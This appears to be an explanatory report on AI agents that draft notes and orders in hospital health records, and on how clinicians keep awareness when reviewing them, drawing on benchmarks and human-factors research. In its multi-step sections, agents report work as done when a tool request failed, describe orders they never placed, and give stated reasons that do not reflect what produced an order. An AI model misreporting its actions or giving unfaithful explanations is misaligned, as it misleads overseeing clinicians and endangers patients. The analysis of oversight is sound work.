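# Keeping clinicians aware of the patient when AI assistants act on records and treatment plans

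## What the assistants do and what the clinician has to know

A clinical assistant, also called an agent, is software that carries out several linked steps on a patient's record or treatment plan. It is built on a large language model, a program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. The assistant may read the chart, summarise it, draft a note, prepare prescriptions and propose what to do next. Some products stop for a clinician's approval at every step, while others complete several steps first. Either way, a doctor or another licensed professional usually signs the result, and the hospital then treats it as that person's own work.

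Hospitals buy these systems mostly to save time. In KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026), one local health centre says it began a trial of note-taking software because its physicians were spending 60% of their time documenting visits. Clinicians who use the software there now spend 30% less time on documentation.

The drawback is harder to measure. To write a discharge plan without an assistant, a clinician has to open the laboratory results, the medicine list and the last few notes, and learns about the patient's condition in the process. A clinician who signs a finished plan may not have opened any of them. The safety question is whether the clinician still knows enough about the patient to catch a mistake, and can still do something about it.

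### The record, the order and the signature

The electronic health record (the record) is a hospital's or clinic's digital system for notes, results, medicines and orders. A few companies, including Epic and Oracle Health, sell the large systems. Epic, the biggest in the United States, holds 43.7% of the acute-care market according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), so one design decision at Epic affects many wards.

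An order is an instruction in the record that other people carry out. For example, a pharmacist dispenses a drug, a nurse gives it, or a technician draws blood. A pended order is one that a person or program has prepared but no authorised clinician has signed. It stays in the record and has no effect until a clinician signs it.

The clinician's signature releases the order and records a judgement that this action suits this patient today. Software can do all the preparation, but the judgement depends on what the signer knows. The record shows only that somebody signed, not whether they spent ten minutes with the chart or two seconds. Signing a drafted note carries a similar risk, because the next reader, possibly another assistant, takes its contents as fact.

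### How an assistant differs from an alert or a chatbot

Hospitals have long used predictive software. KCUR reports that the University of Kansas Health System has used AI in care since 2013, beginning with a model that catches emergencies early. This kind of software scans records for signs of conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and flags the patient. The clinician decides what the alert means and takes any action that follows. A chatbot answers questions in text, and a person has to make any change to the record that an answer calls for.

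An assistant works in a loop. It starts from a goal, such as preparing a patient for discharge. The model generates a plan and then a request to a tool, a separate program that can, for instance, search the medicine list or create a pended order. The tool runs and returns a result, which is added to the text the model uses to generate its next request. The loop continues until the model produces a finished output or reaches a limit the designers set.

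In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Epic is building AI agents into its EHR*, Sean McGunigal, Epic's director of AI, says developers used to code the steps of a workflow, whereas now "we instead give an agent a purpose." The person approving a coded workflow can read it before it goes live, but they can't review an agent's steps in the same way, because the steps and the agent's choice of sources can vary from one patient to the next.

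Radiologists sometimes notice something unexpected on a chest X-ray and recommend follow-up, and busy clinics lose track of the recommendation. TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, a report from a health-technology conference in March 2026, covers a tool for this problem. Jackie Gerhart, Epic's chief medical officer, said the tool reads the radiologist's report, enters the finding in the patient's record and schedules the follow-up appointment. Epic credits its software with a 69% rate of early lung cancer detection at The Christ Hospital in Cincinnati, against a national average of 46%. One hospital can differ from the national average for many other reasons, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tool contributed. Still, the task is sensible to hand over, because an unnecessary appointment does much less harm than a lost finding.

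### What hospitals are using in late 2026

On 2 February, Oracle Health expanded its Clinical AI Agent to create orders during visits for laboratory tests, imaging, prescriptions, referrals and follow-up appointments, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Two days later, Epic made the other big release of the year, AI Charting, which listens to the visit, drafts the note and suggests orders during the conversation. J.D. Whitlock, chief information officer of Dayton Children's in Ohio, warned in the same report that vendors were releasing such features faster than many health systems could absorb them, and that rushed decisions were a likely result.

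At least seven organisations were using AI Charting on release day, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026). Corey Miller, a vice president at Epic, called it "more of a passive scribe" for now and said the company aimed to make it an active assistant throughout the visit. "Passive" understates what the software does, since it already prepares orders. But the clinician can check those orders against a fresh memory of the conversation they came from, which isn't possible when an assistant works overnight or across a whole hospital stay.

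By August, Epic's charting tool, Chart with Art, was live in more than 70 specialties, and nurses at 11 health systems were using it at the bedside, according to company figures reported by Fierce Healthcare. Oracle added chart summaries to its agent the same month. TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features* describes a system that manages several agents at once to coordinate clinical tasks, with clinicians still responsible for reviewing, editing and signing the documentation. Oracle's product page also lists functions its agents do not have yet, such as software that "is planned to organize appointments," so it helps to check vendor material for that kind of wording.

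Epic's Ergo Visit, also from August, combines several functions in one outpatient appointment. Before the visit, Art (the assistant for clinicians) and Emmie (the one for patients) build a list of topics, and during it the clinician can ask Art questions (TechTarget, *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM*, 2026). In Epic's example, Amanda Martin, a physician assistant at Ochsner Health in Louisiana, saw a patient after open-heart surgery. She spent the first fifteen minutes inspecting the incisions, photographing them for the surgeon and talking about diet. Meanwhile, Art drafted orders for the ointments and medicines she had discussed and prepared the notes for her review.

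Healthcare Dive reported that four Ochsner clinicians began piloting Ergo Visit on 3 August and that five physicians elsewhere were also testing it. Nine users in their first weeks can tell whether the product is pleasant to work with, but not how often it makes a rare and dangerous mistake.

The summaries that feed it have spread much further, to more than 300 organisations. In Epic's survey, 68% of users said that summaries drawing on other organisations' records had shown them information they would not otherwise have found. That is a real benefit if the finding holds up, but the survey doesn't measure what the summaries left out, which users could know only if they also read the chart.

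Several of the autumn's announcements expand where assistants can act more than what they can do. On 21 October Epic launched Connectors, which lets its agents get information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). The feature also works with agents that hospitals build in Epic's Agent Factory, a platform that early adopters are using now and that Epic plans to make widely available in 2027. With Connectors, an assistant can act outside the record, in applications the signing clinician may never check.

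A day earlier, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported that the company was looking at agents as a way to help health systems manage care and cut appointment delays. The agents were at an exploratory stage, so nobody should plan around them as a product. ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's chatbot for health organisations, also has a new Epic integration. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) collected reactions from five health-system leaders in September. "Integration" can mean anything from reading a chart to preparing an order, so a hospital needs to establish which of these it is getting.

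The agents that health systems run at scale are mostly administrative, executives told Becker's Hospital Review early in the year. At Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, an agent had sorted more than 150,000 IT support tickets in five months. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine said that in high-stakes clinical work "we're still in the first inning." Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth in Arizona was using agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but only in the departments where it had first introduced them.

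Later reports fit the same pattern. In July, HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) described the first Agent Factory agents as automating administrative tasks. In December, KCUR found that Saint Luke's Hospital in Kansas City was focusing its tools on insurance checks.

This should only partly reassure a hospital, because the executives were talking about software that acts by itself. They were not describing tools that draft notes and prepare orders for a clinician to sign, which are already in clinical use. Epic says that AI in its record system assists 1.4 million clinicians a month, though that figure presumably counts every feature, trivial or serious. For most clinicians, then, the pressing issue in late 2026 is how well they review what these tools produce.

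AI assistants are only beginning to help with discharge planning. Epic listed a discharge planning agent among the features due in 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM*, but that 2025 list doesn't show that the agent is in use. Sentara Health, a 12-hospital system in Virginia and North Carolina, uses a more modest tool. Its case managers, who arrange what happens to patients after hospital, use software from the company Regard to summarise the chart, with citations that open the underlying data. TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* reports that the first version covered the patient's history, risks and current status, and that during the pilot the case managers asked for a summary of what had changed in the last 24 hours. Regard added this function, and the case managers now use it more than any other,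 particularly on Mondays before discharge rounds.

### What the clinician has to know before signing

In an invented case, a patient is in hospital with heart failure. Overnight, an assistant prepares a discharge plan with an unsigned order to restart spironolactone, which makes the kidneys retain potassium, because the drug is on an old medicine list. At 07:10 the laboratory posts results showing high potassium and worse kidney function, but the order is still in the plan when the physician opens it to sign.

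What the physician needs at that moment has a name in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines and procedures. Mica Endsley set out the standard account of situation awareness in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). She defined it at three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. In the heart-failure case the levels look like this:

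- **Perception.** The physician sees the 07:10 potassium and kidney results, and sees that spironolactone is among the discharge orders.
- **Comprehension.** The physician understands that a drug which retains potassium is dangerous in a patient whose potassium is already high and whose kidneys are clearing less of it.
- **Projection.** The physician anticipates that the potassium could keep climbing at home, where nobody is taking daily blood samples, and could disturb the heart's rhythm within days.

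The levels build on one another. A physician who never sees the 07:10 result cannot reason about it, however good their pharmacology, and one who reads both facts on the same screen can still fail to connect them. The definition also includes time. A physician who knew this patient thoroughly at six in the evening has an out-of-date picture by 07:10, which is the problem the Sentara case managers wanted to fix when they asked for the last day's changes.

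Endsley distinguished awareness from the decision and its outcome, since people can choose badly despite an accurate picture of the situation, or get lucky despite a poor one. If a physician signs ten good plans without reading them, we know that the assistant was right ten times, but not whether the physician would catch an error in the eleventh. Researchers describe two ways people become less likely to catch errors. In the out-of-the-loop problem, they lose awareness and skill by watching work instead of doing it. In automation bias, they accept a machine's wrong advice or miss a danger because the machine gave no warning.

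Awareness is of little use to a clinician who cannot act on it. Clinicians need authority, which is the practical power to refuse, change, stop or reverse what the assistant does. Hospitals can easily give clinicians responsibility, meaning they must answer for the result, without giving them authority. The physician in the heart-failure case becomes responsible by signing. Their authority depends on details such as whether the screen lets them remove one drug without rejecting the whole plan, and whether they can still stop the order once it has gone to the pharmacy.

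The American Medical Association's October 2026 framework for clinical agents, which is not binding, treats authority and accountability separately. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises it as a set of questions, and the one about authority covers what the AI may do and under what conditions. The association wants providers to assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under that rule, a signature would not settle who is accountable for the spironolactone. If the assistant's design kept the 07:10 result out of the physician's sight, the people who built the assistant and the hospital that switched it on would share the accountability.

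## How a multi-step assistant hides its reasoning and the patient's state

When the physician in the heart-failure case opens the discharge plan, the screen shows a single document. The assistant produced it through a long series of searches, tool results and intermediate text that nobody at the hospital has read. In *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, a primer for clinicians, Kantor (2026) puts the number of model runs behind one such output at dozens, hundreds or even thousands. A chatbot's user can inspect its answer, but Kantor argues that an agent's user has to supervise a whole workflow, sometimes after it has finished.

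Some of the information the physician loses as the assistant works through its steps is about the assistant's reasoning, such as why it used one medicine list and not another. The rest is about the patient, and losing it is more dangerous because the physician may not know that anything is missing.

### The heart-failure case in eight steps

In the invented case, the assistant starts work at 02:00. The newest potassium result is from the previous morning and is at the top of the normal range. Spironolactone is on a medicine list from the spring. According to a clinic letter from the summer, a cardiologist stopped the drug because the patient's potassium had risen.

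The assistant's first step is *retrieving*. It cannot take in the whole record at once, so it sends search requests and works with what comes back. It asks for medicines and recent blood tests, gets both, and never searches the clinic letters. The physician can check every citation in the finished plan, find them all accurate, and still not learn that the assistant skipped the letters, because the plan cannot cite a letter the assistant never opened. An empty search result can mean either that no such document exists or that the search used the wrong term. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), a test built on 2,931 questions from clinicians, includes both problems, because some of its medical terms are case-sensitive and the record holds nothing relevant to some of its questions.

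The next step is *selecting*. A search can return far more than the assistant needs, and the software around the model may cut long results short before the model receives them. This record has two medicine lists, one from spring that includes spironolactone and one from admission that doesn't. The assistant builds on the spring list, which is longer and gives doses. The plan shows the physician only one list and doesn't mention that the two disagree, which would have been the best clue that something had changed.

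*Summarising* can turn "potassium 5.0, up from 4.4 two days earlier" into "electrolytes within normal limits," which is accurate but omits the trend and the date. Real models lose information this way. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a test on copies of real patient records, compared the mistakes of the two highest-scoring models. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes left out a number that the task required. It also described a patient as not taking a type of stomach-acid drug when the chart documented one, pantoprazole.

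In the *inferring* step, the assistant fills gaps in the record. The patient has heart failure, spironolactone is a common treatment for it, and the drug is on a list, so the assistant treats it as a current treatment that the hospital stay interrupted. That guess is reasonable, but it appears in the plan as "resume spironolactone," with nothing to distinguish it from the recorded facts around it. The word "resume" also implies a history that the summer letter contradicts.

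During *planning*, the assistant breaks the discharge into smaller jobs. Some systems give these to sub-agents, which are further model runs with their own instructions and tools, and a coordinating agent (Kantor's "orchestrator") combines the results. The sub-agent for medicines receives the message "kidney function stable, potassium normal, prepare discharge medicines." It doesn't receive the date of the blood test, and nothing in its instructions triggers another search, so it treats yesterday morning's results as current. After the coordinating agent combines the sub-agents' work, the physician can't tell which parts of the plan depend on those results.

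*Acting* creates the pended order. The order contains a drug, a dose and a frequency, but not the potassium value that made the drug look safe. When the new result arrives at 07:10, the order doesn't change, because the run ended hours ago. The physician's screen shows today's date, but the plan on it is based on the patient's condition the previous morning.

Tool requests can also fail. Here the assistant tries to order a blood test for three days after discharge, and the record rejects the request because a required field is missing. *Almanac Copilot* (Zakka, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested its own agent and several older models on 300 synthetic record queries, and the agent completed 74%. Most failures among the best three systems came from invented content in the requests, such as made-up tools, wrong reasons for a medicine, or patient ID numbers confused with dates.

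When *writing back*, the assistant saves a draft discharge summary: "Spironolactone resumed, potassium stable, repeat bloods in three days." None of this has happened yet, but the next reader has no way to know.

The last step is reporting. The assistant's closing message is "Discharge plan ready, medicines reconciled, follow-up arranged," and it doesn't mention the rejected blood test. The system's log contains the failure, but the assistant generates the message separately, and it doesn't have to match the log. Liu and colleagues measured a closely related problem. When the two best models failed to carry out an action, it was usually because the agent described the correct action in its note but never created it in the record. A physician who reads such a note will reasonably believe that the test is booked.

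### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

Many current models generate working text before they answer, and a product can show that text, or a summary of it, as the assistant's reasoning. The physician needs a faithful explanation, meaning a stated reason that reflects what actually produced the output. Working text isn't guaranteed to be faithful, even though it can read like a colleague thinking aloud.

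A language model calculates each next word from all the text in its input. The working text becomes part of that input and influences the answer, but so does everything else in the input, including the old medicine list, which the working text may never mention. An explanation that the physician asks for afterwards is even weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. If the physician asks why the plan includes spironolactone, the model generates a reply from the chart, the plan and the question. It could justify an order entered by accident just as fluently.

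Suppose the assistant gives the reason for its order as "guideline treatment for heart failure," which is medically sound. To test whether this reason produced the order, an engineer can delete spironolactone from the spring list, change nothing else, and rerun the case several times, since outputs vary from run to run. The patient still has heart failure and the guideline still applies. If the order disappears, it depended on the list, which the stated reason left out. The physician who agreed with the guideline should instead have checked whether the list was up to date.

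PhysicianBench uses a second language model to grade an agent's written reasoning against a checklist. The grade measures whether the reasoning is clinically sound, but an agent can score well even if that reasoning had little to do with the order it placed.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent called MIRA, in which o1-preview generated the plans while GPT-4o conducted the conversation and requested tests and drugs. A plan was one input to GPT-4o, so it could not be a record of how GPT-4o arrived at an order.

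The log of tool requests is better evidence than the assistant's own account, because ordinary software records each request and result as it happens. In the heart-failure case, the log would show that the assistant opened the spring medicine list and never opened the clinic letter, but not why. A supervisor investigating a bad order should start with the log and treat the assistant's account as a lead to check. Even a faithful explanation may not help clinicians at the bedside catch more errors.

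### What tests on simulated records have found

Researchers test these agents in a sandbox, a closed copy of a record system where a wrong order can't reach a patient. Most of these sandboxes use FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data that the large vendors also support.

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), an early example now mainly of historical interest, set 300 tasks written by physicians, most of them single actions such as looking up a laboratory value or placing an order. The best of 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67%. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, a later version added calculation tools and a memory that stores new instructions after each failure. The 300 tasks come from only ten templates, so a memory of past failures presumably helps more there than it would on a ward.

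PhysicianBench is much harder. Liu and colleagues adapted its 100 tasks from real consultations in which a primary care physician had asked a specialist for advice, and 11 physicians reviewed the tasks. The agent has to find the data, reason about it, create the orders and write the note, which takes 27 tool requests on average. For orders, a program then checks whether the record contains the right one.

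GPT-5.5 ranked first, completing 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 31.7%. GPT-5.5 completed only 28.0% of tasks correctly in all three attempts. Treatment planning, the kind of work in the heart-failure case, was consistently the hardest category. No model other than GPT-5.5 exceeded 23.5% on it, compared with 43.6% for diagnosis. These results are from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

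Each task has several checkpoints, 670 in all. The table shows at which stage the failed checkpoints occurred.

| Stage | Typical failure in the two best models | GPT-5.5 | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding data | The agent never searched for a result it needed | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| Clinical reasoning | The answer is broadly right but lacks a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning | 42.5% | 50.4% |
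| Carrying out actions | The note describes an order that the record doesn't contain | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Writing the note | The note repeats an error from an earlier stage | 28.1% | 18.4% |

The two best models rarely reached outright wrong conclusions, which makes the reviewer's job harder. A physician would probably notice a plan to treat the wrong disease. It is harder to notice that an otherwise sensible heart-failure plan lacks a repeat potassium test, because the reviewer has to think of the test without seeing it mentioned.

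The MIRA study reported far better results on a different kind of task. Ferber and colleagues gave the agent 574 emergency cases from a Boston hospital, covering eight diagnoses. MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, made a diagnosis and prescribed treatment. Its diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of cases, ranging from 72.4% for pneumonia to 98.6% for appendicitis. On a subset of 311 cases, MIRA scored 87.8%, four board-certified physicians using an interface built for the study scored 78.1%, and a second group, mostly trainees, scored 71.1%.

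MIRA also did well at prescribing. A physician reviewed its prescriptions for 56 patients and found no severe drug interactions, no allergy conflicts and no doses unsuited to the patient's kidney function. This is encouraging, but with only 56 patients, the true rate of such problems could still be as high as about 5%. A hospital that discharges thousands of patients a year would need a much larger sample before relying on this result.

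How the researchers chose the cases matters as much as the scores. They kept only admissions where the emergency department's diagnosis agreed with the final one, which removed patients whose illness became clear later. They also dropped 26 of 600 cases because crucial information was missing, such as a chest X-ray report from another hospital. Dropping these cases is fair in a test of diagnosis, since nobody could have answered them from the data. On a ward, though, the assistant needs to point out that the report is missing.

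The most important omission for the heart-failure case is repeated blood tests. If a patient had the same test more than once in the first 24 hours, MIRA's sandbox kept only the earliest value, so a second potassium result that changes the plan could not appear. PhysicianBench has the same limitation for a different reason. The record in its sandbox changes only when the agent writes to it, so no laboratory result arrives at 07:10 and no nurse adds a note while the agent is working. MedAgentBench, by Jiang and colleagues, checked the format of an agent's orders and then reported them to the agent as successful, so it couldn't show how an agent handles a rejected order.

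These studies also did not include a clinician reviewing the plan before it took effect. PhysicianBench and MIRA measure agents working alone, but in a hospital that requires a signature, the agent would work with a physician who may be tired. Liu and colleagues list such collaboration as future work, along with discharge summaries and inpatient care.

*Asclepius* (2026), which introduces a system for longer clinical tasks, describes earlier agents and their tests as limited to a single patient and free of time pressure. In *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) object that many evaluations neglect changes in the patient over time, interruptions and handovers between people. They propose a protocol that scores whether an agent keeps track of the patient's state through an episode, whether its evidence can be traced, and whether it calls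 for human help at the right moment. The protocol treats missed and unnecessary calls for help as errors with different consequences. They describe it as a step between question-and-answer tests and studies in real clinics, and don't claim that it measures what happens to patients.

### How errors compound

Suppose an assistant takes twelve steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of a run with no errors is then 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times:

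0.99¹² ≈ 0.886

About 89% of runs are free of error. With 27 steps, the average number of tool requests in a PhysicianBench task, that share falls to 76%, so a vendor's figure for accuracy per step can sound excellent even when the whole plan is wrong fairly often. Kantor considers errors that build up across dependent decisions the most important failure of these systems, and criticises the medical literature for concentrating on diagnostic accuracy instead.

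Real steps are not independent, but this changes the 89% less than one might expect. If each of the twelve steps fails in 1% of runs, the error-free share must lie between 88%, when every error falls in a different run, and 99%, when all the errors fall in the same runs. Dependence mostly changes how a bad run looks. In the heart-failure case, the assistant never opens one letter and so produces a misleading summary, an unsafe order and a wrong discharge note that all agree with one another. A physician who checks the order against the summary finds that they match and feels more confident.

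In PhysicianBench, failures in the two best models' written notes came mostly from errors at earlier stages. An average error rate can hide whether errors are concentrated in a few patients. For MIRA, the reviewing physician rated 457 of 468 prescribed doses (97.6%) as numerically correct. The 11 wrong doses could belong to 11 different patients, about a fifth of the 56 in the sample, or several could belong to one patient with a complicated medicine list. A hospital would respond differently in each case, so it should ask for errors per patient as well as per prescription.

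Dependence also weakens the safeguard of running the assistant twice and comparing the results. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of PhysicianBench tasks on one attempt. If every task were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, it would succeed three times in a row on about 10% of tasks and at least once in three attempts on about 85%. The actual figures were 28.0% and 57.4%. The model solves some tasks fairly reliably and fails others repeatedly, so two runs that agree may share a mistake.

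The simple multiplication ignores that later steps can correct earlier errors. If checks catch and correct half of the errors, each step's error rate drops to 0.5%, and about 94% of twelve-step runs end without an error. But a check has to use a source other than the text it is checking. A tool that fetches the newest potassium value just before it creates the order can correct everything that went wrong in earlier steps, provided the result has arrived. If the assistant only rereads its own summary, it finds the same "electrolytes within normal limits" and repeats the error.

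Software with fixed rules is useful here because it doesn't generate its answers. MIRA's tools accepted laboratory tests only from a list of valid codes, so the model could not request a test that didn't exist. This removes one kind of error that Zakka and colleagues saw, but it doesn't prevent a valid order for the wrong drug.

The PhysicianBench results also show that an agent that takes fewer steps is not always safer. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.9 tool requests per task, against 16.2 for Claude Opus 4.7, which completed 29.3% of tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra searching kept GPT-5.5's answers closer to the data in the chart. But Kimi-K2.6 averaged 42.4 requests and completed only 17.0% of tasks, so the number of steps alone does not indicate quality.

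### When assistants read what assistants wrote

The errors described so far stay within one run. When an assistant writes its draft back to the record, an error can persist after the run, because the next assistant treats the draft as part of the patient's history. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested how AI-written text in a record affects the next model that reads it.

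The researchers took 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care records that predates AI note-writing, and had one model add text to the notes. Seven models, including the one that had added the text, then read the notes and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The added text was synthetic, so it doesn't reproduce the mixture of human and AI writing in a hospital today, but it let the researchers compare two versions of the same record and know exactly what differed.

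In one experiment, researchers added AI summaries of the existing notes to patient records until the summaries made up between 5% and 50% of the record. For comparison, they added the same length of copied human text or standard filler. Seven models then wrote discharge summaries from the records. The AI summaries made these discharge summaries slightly worse, while the other additions had little effect. Compared with copied human text, filling a quarter of the record with AI summaries lowered a score for word overlap with the clinician's own summary by 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points across all seven models. Filling half the record lowered one model's accuracy, which another model rated on a five-point scale, by 0.47 points relative to copied human text.

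These effects are modest. The drop in rated accuracy is about half of the ordinary variation between two summaries of one record. But the word-overlap score fell for every reader. The score barely moved when a model reworded human notes without changing their content, so the harm came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style. Part of the cause was that the later summaries grew longer and included more claims that the clinician's version lacked.

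A second experiment is closer to the spironolactone problem. The researchers edited one passage in each record to mention a diagnosis absent from the rest of the record, always as a possibility, such as "cannot exclude." The comparison record had the same passage, also reworded by AI, without the diagnosis. The main reader model included the planted diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the condition commonly accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Across the five other readers scored, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for common conditions and from 2.5% to 23.9% for rare ones. Summaries that included the diagnosis almost always presented it as a possibility, and at most 0.6% of summaries stated it as confirmed.

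A more capable model may not solve this. The two readers with the highest accuracy ratings on the original records passed on the planted diagnoses most often. This makes sense because every reader was instructed to rely only on the notes and preserve any uncertainty in them. A careful reader that follows those instructions will repeat a doubtful diagnosis because it cannot tell that the doubt came from a machine and not a doctor. General quality scores barely changed, so a hospital that monitors only average summary quality would miss the problem.

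A clinician on the team checked 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record. He agreed with the automated scoring on 22. He found that only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses were unsupported, because the method for choosing them relied on billing codes and some were reasonable suspicions for that patient. Seven of those 14 reached the later summary, and he judged that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in the patient's care.

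## What supervising clinicians miss

When an AI assistant writes the discharge plan, the physician checks the plan instead of producing it. Human factors researchers have disputed for more than forty years that checking is easier, which a hospital assumes when it treats a signature as a safeguard. Most of their evidence comes from control rooms, cockpits and laboratories, and the main clinical experiments so far test simpler tasks than reviewing an agent's work.

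### Why watching is harder than doing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who control industrial processes. She observed that engineers automate the parts of the job they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. Both tasks depend on knowing the state of the plant, and operators used to learn that by running it themselves.

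According to Bainbridge, people who control a plant by hand keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have already made from its readings, rather than a list of the readings themselves. This knowledge takes time to build up, so manual operators might arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching hasn't built up this knowledge, and in an emergency has to act on very little information.

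A physician who writes a discharge plan learns about the patient while writing it. For example, they notice that the potassium has risen and decide to avoid anything that would raise it further. They still remember that decision when a new result arrives at 07:10. A physician who opens a finished plan at 07:15 has made none of these decisions and won't learn as much about the patient from two minutes of reading.

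Clinicians may also miss errors because their attention lapses. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That figure doesn't transfer directly to physicians, who read documents rather than watch a dial, but they too have very little to catch when plan after plan is correct. Some plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Clinicians can likewise tick a compulsory box marked "I have reviewed this plan" without noticing what the plan says.

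She also described a contradiction in the operator's job. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors and does it faster, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A plan to resume spironolactone in heart failure looks acceptable, so a clinician who checks it this way could approve it when it is unsafe for the patient.

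This part of the argument is weaker in medicine than in a chemical plant, because the safety of one order often depends on a few facts, and a physician can check a potassium value in seconds. But the physician has to know which fact matters for that order, and the current value has to be where they will see it.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose an assistant proposes a slightly higher dose of diuretic, a drug that removes fluid, each time a heart-failure patient gains weight. The patient's weight stays steady, each small dose increase looks reasonable, and the physician may not notice that the heart is getting worse. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for such unusual changes as well as correct them.

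Thorough checking also adds work. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. A hospital can't count on getting both the full time savings from an AI assistant and a full independent check of its work.

### Experiments on automation that fails

Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and industrial experience. Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran a direct test, reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, an older kind of software that applies rules taken from specialists, and then had the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People's level of control over the task was a major factor in how much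 awareness they lost.

Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including reduced vigilance and changes in the feedback people received. They concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it. If they are right, telling physicians to pay closer attention will achieve little, because they can read attentively and still be passive. Giving them part of the work would help more.

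Nineteen years later, a group including Linda Onnasch and Christopher Wickens pooled the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. According to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), more automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked, but made performance worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

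To rank the systems, the researchers divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In a hospital, an alert for an abnormal potassium result belongs to the first stage, a summary showing that the kidneys are getting worse to the second, a pended order to the third, and a pump that changes a dose by itself to the fourth. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage.

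The researchers then used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently each outcome rose or fell as automation increased. Tau is +1 when every increase in automation comes with a higher rank on the outcome, and −1 when every increase comes with a lower one.

| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
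| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistent the effects were, not how large. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. A correlation of −0.34 therefore doesn't mean performance dropped by a third. Five experiments pointed to a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

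In the second row of the table, the automation stopped completely and people had to do the job by hand. Everyone on a ward knows when the record system goes down. The error in the heart-failure case is less obvious because the assistant still delivers a finished plan. The meta-analysis counted failures to notice wrong advice as signs of poor awareness, so the mixed results in its fourth row are more relevant to a physician signing plans.

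The most practical finding concerns the step from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared systems before and after that step, the correlation with normal performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The second figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments, the ones that measured performance after a breakdown. The suggested explanation is that people know a situation better when they have chosen the action themselves. A physician who reads a chart summary still has to choose the action, whereas a pended order comes with the action already chosen.

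### The objection from realistic work settings

Participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether the effect would hold for expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The operators worked through test procedures for a pressure relief system, either manually or with a computerised procedure system set to one of three degrees of automation.

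The predicted losses did not appear. When a valve failed to close, crews handled the fault no worse with more automation, and their situation awareness improved on the study's own measure. Wickens and colleagues quote Jamieson and Skraaning as concluding that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems."

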